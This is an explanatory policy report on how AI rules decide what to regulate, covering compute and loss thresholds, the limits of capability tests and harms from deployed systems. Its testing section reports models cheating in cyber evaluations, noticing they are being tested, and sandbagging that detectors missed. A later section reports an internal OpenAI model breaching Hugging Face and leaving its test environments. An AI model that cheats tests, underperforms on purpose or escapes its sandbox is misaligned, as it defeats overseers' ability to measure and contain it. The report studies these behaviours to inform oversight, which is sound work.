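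In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a US drug-discovery company reported that they had used software designed to find promising medicines to look for toxic molecules instead. They ran the experiment for a conference on the misuse of science. In under six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical warfare agents. The researchers made none of them, and turning a predicted toxin into a weapon would still require someone to obtain the ingredients, produce the substance and deliver it. But the software was able to propose these molecules without a persona or any ability to converse.

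The broadest attempt to rank such systems is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in its highest-concern group. Eight of the 13 were fully open source, so anyone could download and change them. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues explain in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index scores tools by how much their capabilities could aid misuse, how mature they are and how available they are, and that it does not name the tools in its final assessment.

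Withholding the names is understandable, since a published list would help anyone looking for the most dangerous tool, but it makes the scores harder for outsiders to check. If none of the 13 tools can hold a conversation, a rule triggered by surface humanlikeness would miss them all. A rule that covered only models that outperform people in most domains would miss them too. These tools also tend to use much less training compute than the largest language models.

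It is less certain how many of these tools are dangerous in practice. The index is a structured judgment of what tools could contribute to misuse, and a tool can score high even if no one has tried to misuse it. Peppin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the existing research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, found it immature and often speculative, and concluded that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. Language models have improved greatly since then, so that conclusion is weak evidence about today's models. Their criticism of methods still applies to any study that concludes a tool makes an attack likely because it can design a protein, without testing the steps between.

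Language models and biological tools call for different tests. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) treats them as different threat surfaces, or routes to misuse. A language model might help a beginner work out what to do next, whereas a specialized tool mostly helps someone who already understands its output. The two can also work together if a general assistant learns to run the specialized tool and explain the results. Conversation would then add to the danger by reducing the skill required, but the useful part would be clear instruction, which a model can give in the style of a manual.

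These tools also need different safeguards, because they may have no chat interface where a request can be refused. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends managed access, in which developers assess each tool's risk, give more trusted users more access, and check that users have a legitimate purpose. Someone could get around these controls by rebuilding a restricted tool from its published description, so AISI has tested whether AI coding agents can do that.

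A developer can also target the cause of the hazard by leaving dangerous data out of a model's training. In October 2026 AISI reported that this filtering worked well for open-weight protein models and did little damage to their other uses, but that further training might restore what it had removed.

### How much a test can miss

A good test can show that a model can do something, but showing that it can't is much harder, because testers may not have tried hard enough. AISI found that giving AI agents more computation changed both their measured ability and how fast the field seemed to be progressing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy, but AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

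The type of task can matter just as much. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen. Every model scored near the maximum when the testers had planted a flaw. All nine leading models scored zero on a real flaw in a large piece of software, although the firm's report also credits Anthropic's best models with spotting it. A regulator who saw only one of these tests would conclude either that all the models were dangerous or that none was.

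The usual reply is to treat any result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". More effort can reveal capabilities that earlier tests missed, so regulators can rely more on a finding that a model is dangerous than on a finding that it is safe. They could require testers to spend at least as much as a serious attacker would. That would leave some doubt, but it would stop a developer from declaring a model safe after a few cheap attempts.

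A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide the environment's owner, but the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator. An agent could use such clues to decide when to underperform deliberately, which developers call "sandbagging", though this result doesn't show that the agent would do so. Cheating can instead make a model look more skilled than it is, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

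Testers have partial answers to both problems. They can read the record of what a model did and discard successes obtained by cheating. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to vary the wording of questions, compare different tests of the same ability, and check whether a low score reflects a refusal or deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. AISI ran an exercise in which one team trained some models to sandbag and another tried to find them using ten detection methods, but could not do so reliably. Briefly retraining a model on correct answers looked more promising because it can bring out a hidden ability, but it requires access to the model's internals.

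Tests also cover only the harms that somebody thought of. Zero Energy was less limited, because its designers left the models to find a route that nobody had planted, but they still chose network intrusion as the harm. The Forum recommends adding general tests of reasoning and knowledge, which may reveal a sudden improvement that the specialized tests miss, and having experts review any new kind of ability. A broad comparison of models can therefore be a sound reason to examine a model more closely.

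Company frameworks concentrate on mass casualties and loss of control, so a companion chatbot that makes lonely teenagers emotionally dependent on it could pass every test in them. The same method could be used to test for dependence. Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long trial much like such a test, with a less humanlike version of the chatbot as the baseline. But the trial needed thousands of participants, and no developer has a threshold for how attached users may become.

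Developers run many of these tests on their own products. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, tested Astra against it, chose the safeguards and began rewriting the framework as the model approached the threshold. Still, its rating of Astra shows that a company can report an unwelcome result about itself, and AISI's later tests supported that rating. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a further step, in which OpenAI brings in four outside organizations to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

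Government testers are more independent, but they still need a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model with its safeguards off. They also need a supply of new tests. Like Zero Energy, AISI's earlier ranges lacked active defenders, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that future tests must include them because models are close to solving everything on undefended networks. Each new range takes months to build, and no agency could run one on every model a company or university trains. A law that relies on capability tests therefore needs a quicker way to decide which models to test first.

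## How well training compute tracks dangerous capability

Training compute is the obvious way to decide which models to test first, because developers can estimate it before training begins and several laws already use it. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. About two of those operations process the token, and about four work out how the parameter should change. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

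### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework |
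| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The company had to report its training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that trigger its strictest duties once the model's training compute passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A provider can argue that its model lacks them, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its number of users. Regulators can therefore correct the threshold when it wrongly includes a model or misses one.

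California's SB 53 includes a training-compute threshold in its definition of a frontier model, so a model below the threshold falls outside the law even if it is excellent at breaking into networks. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. The state gets less of this evidence when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the developer has no duty under the law to publish a report on that model or to report an incident it causes. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as states that have followed California's approach.

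The 2023 order set a second threshold, a thousand times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences. EvolutionaryScale, a US company, trained the protein model ESM3 with about 10²⁴ operations, which is ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one. SB 53 has no separate threshold for biology.

### The case for counting operations

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the main defense of these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Adding compute reduces a language model's prediction errors in a fairly regular way, a pattern known as a scaling law, and models that predict better can usually do more, including more harm. Regulators can also check a developer's compute figure against data center records. Cutting compute to avoid a rule usually weakens the model, whereas a developer can remove a humanlike persona by deleting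 a few paragraphs of instructions. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts most universities and small firms.

Heim and Koessler recommended training compute as an initial filter and didn't claim that it measures danger. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs.

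Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. No model on the market at the time had reached the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold was based on a guess about future models.

Hooker also pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released the next year, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10²³ operations. The Llama model performed better with roughly a fifth of the compute, so a threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker model. She recommended updating thresholds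 as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Outsiders could rarely check how the thresholds applied to the best commercial models, because companies kept their compute figures secret. Anthropic gave an early clue when it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that its 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ model, but that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mollick's note on his blog.

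On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had still used less than 10²⁶ operations, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Many used "considerably less", according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread that quotes the company. McCandlish clarified that the count includes training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts.

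This is the strongest evidence so far that California's threshold misses models that matter. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face breach outside the rules. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

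But no one can calculate the threshold's miss rate from the statement, because it doesn't identify the models below the line or give the compute each one used. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread, notes that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. In that case, the threshold covered the models most in need of testing but missed the next tier. Otherwise, it also missed the most dangerous models, including the first to complete one of AISI's simulated networks.

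Nesov also couldn't tell the precision of the operations Anthropic had counted, which matters because modern chips can complete more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers. He also suspects that one of the smaller models learned partly from a larger one. If so, the smaller model's total depends on whether it includes the compute used to train the larger one.

Anthropic described a threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. He can't see the competitors' records, so this is a guess, and it reflects well on Anthropic. The change would burden Anthropic less than it may appear to, because European rules already cover any model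 above 10²⁵ that the company offers in Europe.

### Better algorithms, more practice and narrower data

Compute measures how many operations went into training a model, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, such as improving the network's design or choosing better training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls this software efficiency. Nesov, for example, guesses that Anthropic used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train Fable 5.0 and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. If he is right, a developer using those methods could build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ operations.

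A fixed threshold therefore becomes less strict each year. If efficiency triples annually, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would make up for only about two years of progress at that rate. McCandlish also expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, which could make efficiency rise faster.

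Reinforcement learning also makes compute and ability diverge. A model trained on a great deal of code may still be bad at finishing long programming tasks, and practice on tasks that a computer can check may improve it quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before. The growth sped up in April 2024, roughly when developers began to focus on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before answering. Regulators can count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but an operation used to practice network intrusion may add far more danger than one used to train on old web pages.

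A model trained on protein data doesn't need to learn French or the rules of cricket, so it can be very good at biology with a small fraction of a chatbot's compute. The 2023 order set a lower compute threshold for biology for this reason. But lawmakers would have to choose a separate threshold for every dangerous specialty they could think of, and they have much less experience of how danger grows with compute in biology than in language.

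### A limit based on prediction

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes measuring what a model learned in pretraining instead of how many operations the training used. He argues that a model's skills mostly draw on one underlying process, learning to predict a huge body of data, and that developers should track how well each model does this. The usual measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

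Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a long text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(correct token)

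Here *N* is the number of tokens. A probability of 90% adds about 0.11 to the total, 50% adds 0.69, and 10% adds 2.3. A lower loss therefore means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that, by OpenAI's measurements, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and the company's latest models are below 0.8. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until people can better understand and monitor AI. One milestone for moving past a limit could be a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written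 reasoning. He didn't say where the first limit should be.

A limit on loss would at least account for better pretraining algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. If a company finds a way to train a model that learns more from the same number of operations, the loss falls even though the compute doesn't change. Developers can also measure loss during pretraining, before the results of most capability tests are available.

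That advantage has mattered more since early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Loss would have been a poor warning sign in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's index was speeding up during those years, and a regulator watching only loss would have missed it.

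### GPT-4.5 and o3

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December and published his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit, because it ignores reinforcement learning. His comparison of OpenAI's models uses AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives the figures:

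| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. OpenAI trained o1 heavily with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

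If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Any limit strict enough to stop o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5, and any limit that stopped o1 would also have stopped GPT-4o, the least capable of the four. A compute threshold might well have had the same problem, since Mowshowitz attributes GPT-4.5's low loss to its size.

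GPT-4.5 was also the model judges most often took for a human in Jones and Bergen's three-party test. So a rule based on how human a system seems and a rule based on loss would both have singled out GPT-4.5, even though o3 was more capable. The two rankings may agree because a model that predicts human writing better should also imitate it better. But the test didn't include o3, and GPT-4.5 did well only when it was given a persona.

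The index measures general capability, so these figures don't show that o3 was more dangerous. A regulator would still need tests of hacking or biology to compare the two models' hazards. The mistake may also matter less now that loss is falling quickly. GPT-4.5 led o3 by 0.026, a difference that took more than a year at the old rate but takes about two months at the new one. A limit at 0.7 would be so far below both models that their order would hardly matter.

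*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a better estimate of what a limit on loss would miss. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models to fit a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. For models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same pattern holds for the leading companies, freezing loss would cut the speed of progress by about half. With only 19 models, the estimate is rough, and progress could plausibly continue at anywhere from 35% to 75% of its normal speed. Freezing loss would also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, so progress might slow by less than the formula predicts.

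Kaplan thinks that shift is itself dangerous, because a company that can't improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be the riskier way to make a model more capable. A compute limit that counts both stages would give companies less reason to switch.

### Making loss comparable, and gaming it

Developers can also change their loss without changing what a model can do, for example by changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other's splits it into 150, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. As Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token directly would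 make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are.

This problem is fairly easy to solve. Testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Ivanov made his scores independent of the tokenizer. But the companies would also have to test their models on the same text. OpenAI measured its loss on code from its own codebase, which outsiders can't see, and Kaplan says that only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Some critics suspect that OpenAI's recent models do better partly because they learned from more code. Ivanov found, however, that the choice of text made little difference for open-weight models.

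Deliberate gaming would be harder to prevent. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to any correct token that contains a Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could use a subtler method to make its model slightly worse at predicting the test text. This is another case of Goodhart's law, which applies less to compute because a company can't easily make a training run look smaller without hiding equipment or falsifying records.

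Kaplan wants companies to track several measures instead, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the danger that worries him and Pachocki, but they are harder to measure than loss.

### Deciding what to test

Compute works better as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler suggest, than as a way to decide which models are dangerous. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 20 are dangerous. A compute filter selects 100 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones. Thorough testing then identifies 12 of those 15 and wrongly flags 4 harmless models. The regulator has run 100 tests instead of 1,000, and three quarters of the models it flags are dangerous.

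But 8 of the 20 dangerous models went undetected. Tests missed three of them, and nobody tested the other five. Better tests could find only the first three. A lower compute threshold might catch some of the other five, but it would require more testing. Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ makes sense for this purpose, because a false alarm leads only to reporting and testing. A false alarm would have more serious consequences under the temporary pause that Sanders and Casar propose at the same threshold.

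Some dangerous systems would fall below any practical compute threshold. A threshold low enough to include most specialized biological tools, for example, would also include many ordinary models. Small models distilled from larger ones can also fall below the threshold. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which also covered some models distilled from frontier models.

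Compute thresholds can also miss changes to existing models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than that. The training that made Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots warmer and less accurate also used far less.

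Other measures could catch some of these systems if any one of them were enough to require testing. A regulator might test a model because it used a lot of compute, had an unusually low loss, did much better than its predecessor on general tests, or was trained on data about dangerous viruses. Schuett's combined conditions reduce false alarms because a system must meet all of them. Requiring only one condition would miss fewer dangerous models but test more harmless ones, which is the better trade when the tests are affordable and a miss could be catastrophic.

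California may adopt baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, which are among the recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would still need to decide which models to test most thoroughly, and training compute could help it choose.

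Training compute doesn't help regulators find systems that make unfair decisions about people. A formula that scores job applicants can take less computation to train than a phone performs in a second. Whether it harms anyone depends on what it measures, how often it is wrong and whether an employer relies on it, so a regulator has to look at how people use it.

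## What records of deployed systems show

How people use a system often becomes public only after someone complains, sues or calls for an inquiry. Capability tests mostly describe harm that could happen, but most of the records from these cases describe harm that already has, though a few concern systems that alarmed people without hurting anyone.

### The Furby ban

Furby was a furry robot toy that went on sale in the United States in 1998. The Hustle's *Furby or foe?* describes how it first spoke its own language and gradually switched to its owner's, so it seemed to be learning to talk. On December 10, 1998, the National Security Agency told its staff not to bring Furbies to work. HeinOnline's *Fur-bidden Tech* (2024) reproduces the alert, which grouped the toy with cameras and audio recorders. The agency believed that Furby had a built-in recorder and could use a synthetic voice to repeat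 what it heard.

The Washington Post reported the NSA's ban on Furbys in January 1999. According to 404 Media's *These Are the Notorious NSA Furby Documents Showing Spy Agency Freaking Out*, the agency feared that a Furby might learn from classified discussions near it and repeat them later. Mental Floss' *Did the Pentagon Really Ban Furbys?* reports that the Pentagon and a naval shipyard also banned the toy.

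Furby couldn't do any of this. It had no recorder and only played phrases its makers had programmed into it. Its apparent progress in English was also programmed.

The NSA's underlying rule, which banned recording equipment from secure offices, was sensible. It depended on what a device could do and where it was, not on whether it seemed alive. The agency mistakenly inferred from the toy's behavior that it could record, when a technician could have opened one and looked for a recorder. The mistake did little harm, because employees only had to leave a toy at home. A toy that sent speech to a company's servers would deserve the same ban, whether or not it had a face.

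### Chatbots and the deaths of young users

Character.AI lets users talk to AI characters and create their own. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in a federal court in Florida over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that he had been struggling with his mental health. Other parents sued in Colorado, New York and Texas. They alleged that the chatbots had encouraged emotional dependence, self-harm or violent thoughts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. The families also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders in a deal worth about $2.7 billion.

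In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle several of the lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). They did not disclose the terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Character.AI had announced a ban on minors in October 2025.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company planned to keep the service running while it looked for a buyer. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to its intellectual property.

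Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes their description of the characters as "designed to mimic human conversation". The attorneys general also wrote that the company had marketed the service as harmless entertainment despite knowing it posed serious safety risks. The states filed a notice to protect their right to object later, and the court did not have to decide whether these claims, which are also allegations, were true.

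In the Character.AI cases, children died or were hurt, their parents blamed the chatbots, and the companies settled. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, so the settlements don't establish that the chatbots caused the harm. The bankruptcy doesn't establish it either, since the cost of lawsuits can bankrupt a company whether or not the claims are true.

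The number of deaths is also weak evidence about what caused them. The attorneys general said more than 20 million people used the service each month. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide in any year even if the chatbots had no effect. The conversations are better evidence, because they can show whether a chatbot discouraged a child from seeking help or kept him talking when he was in danger. A court would have examined them at trial alongside everything else in the child's life. The controlled experiments can't provide this evidence, because the longest ones lasted about a month and had adult participants.

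The same problem of proof arises with ChatGPT, a more general product. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his confidant and had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility.

If the families are right, surface humanlikeness was part of the cause in both cases, because a teenager is unlikely to confide in a search engine for months. All of the companion chatbot laws, which use humanlikeness as a trigger, would cover Character.AI, but only the broader ones would cover ChatGPT. The amount of computation used to train either model has little bearing on what the parents allege. A capability test could have been useful if testers had examined how the chatbot responds to a distressed child over many long conversations.

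### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to find people who had supposedly been overpaid social security benefits. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, had no chatbot, and the people it harmed mostly dealt with letters, online forms and debt collectors.

Benefits in Australia depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held income figures for longer periods. The system spread that income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$13,000 in total, then lose her job, claim benefits for the other half and correctly report that she is earning nothing. The system would spread the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, and find A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight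 that she received benefits.

The recipient then had to explain the difference. If she couldn't find payslips from years earlier, the government decided she owed the money. It could take repayments from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

During a class action, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated only in this way. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge, Bernard Murphy, thought it should have been obvious that many people on benefits have casual or irregular work and that averaging would therefore produce false debts.

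A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The Australian Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also refers to more than 500,000 victims, which is higher than the court's count of people with unlawful debts.

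In 2021 Murphy had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and the claimants added an allegation of misfeasance in public office, which roughly means deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. In June 2026 the court approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of the A$112 million settlement of 2021. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

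Robodebt, a system that nobody could mistake for a person, has also been linked to deaths. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to Robodebt claims. The settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death. Beach was approving the settlement and had not held a trial on the cause of each death.

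Robodebt arguably wasn't AI. The Royal Commission described it as a set of business rules that could do only what its programmers had specified, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research center in Adelaide, argues in GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* that the scheme was ordinary human decision-making applied on a large scale. He is right that people made the bad decision, but automation let officials repeat it hundreds of thousands of times without looking at anyone's payslips. A law covering only systems that can think like a human would not have applied to Robodebt.

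### MiDAS and the Dutch benefits scandal

In October 2013 Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The state was short of money after the 2008 recession, and its unemployment agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). MiDAS also searched six years of old claims.

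Michigan later acknowledged that 93% of the fraud findings MiDAS made without human review were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By the time of that report, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and it was still checking others. The confirmed share was lower than 93% partly because the 50,000 included cases that people had reviewed.

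The figure for appeals is similar. A state audit in February 2016 found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal are probably more likely than others to be innocent, so this figure alone could exaggerate the system's error rate. But the auditor also found that the agency hadn't properly notified people of the accusations, and many may have missed the deadline to appeal.

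The accused faced large penalties, and the state took money from some people's wages and tax refunds. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that they could seek compensation, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on harm involving AI, about 40,000 people had been accused but only about 8,100 were eligible for a payment, an average of roughly $2,500 each before legal costs. Only people who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015 qualified, so the rest got nothing from this settlement even if they had been falsely accused.

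The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved more advanced software. The tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often ordered them to repay years of benefits. It chose which applications to inspect partly with a risk model that learned from earlier cases and used Dutch citizenship as an indicator. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government has offered recognized victims at least €30,000 each. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

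The model was only part of the problem. Officials also applied the benefits law so strictly that a parent who couldn't document a small payment could lose the whole year's allowance. A better model would have flagged fewer innocent parents, but those it flagged would still have faced financial ruin over a minor mistake.

### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 caused harm before anyone had deployed them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an internal research model the company never intended to release drove most of the activity. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and users' credentials.

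Hugging Face did not yet know whose system had attacked it when it concluded that the attacker was an autonomous AI system. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend. The attack therefore didn't depend on passing for a person, and its speed and volume were unlike a person's work.

The main account of the causes comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the incident was portrayed, though its technical report was unflattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI (2026) also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

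A rule based on hacking ability could have covered these models during testing if it had applied inside the company and required secure test environments. The rule would have had to rely on earlier results or estimates, because testers were still finding out what the models could do. Whether a compute threshold would have covered the internal model depends on training figures that OpenAI keeps secret.

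### How rules based on use work

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known rules triggered by where and how a system is used. A system can count as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that European law already requires an outside body to check, such as many medical devices. It can also count as high-risk if its use is on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

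Each area covers only certain uses. In education, for example, the list includes a system that marks exams but not a chatbot that explains fractions. The Act also exempts some listed systems from high-risk status if they do not materially influence a decision, for instance because they only prepare files for an official. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

Developers of high-risk systems must assess and manage risks, use suitable data, keep detailed records, make human oversight possible, and monitor the systems after selling them. Many public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. These duties address several of the failures in Michigan and the Netherlands, where officials relied on suspicions raised by automated systems without properly checking them.

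Most of the duties for the listed uses were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and the duties for regulated products to August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A European welfare agency can therefore run a fraud-detection model for an extra 16 months before it has to meet the duties for listed uses. Other laws still apply in the meantime. The Dutch authority's fine, for instance, was based on data protection law and didn't require anyone to decide whether the model was AI.

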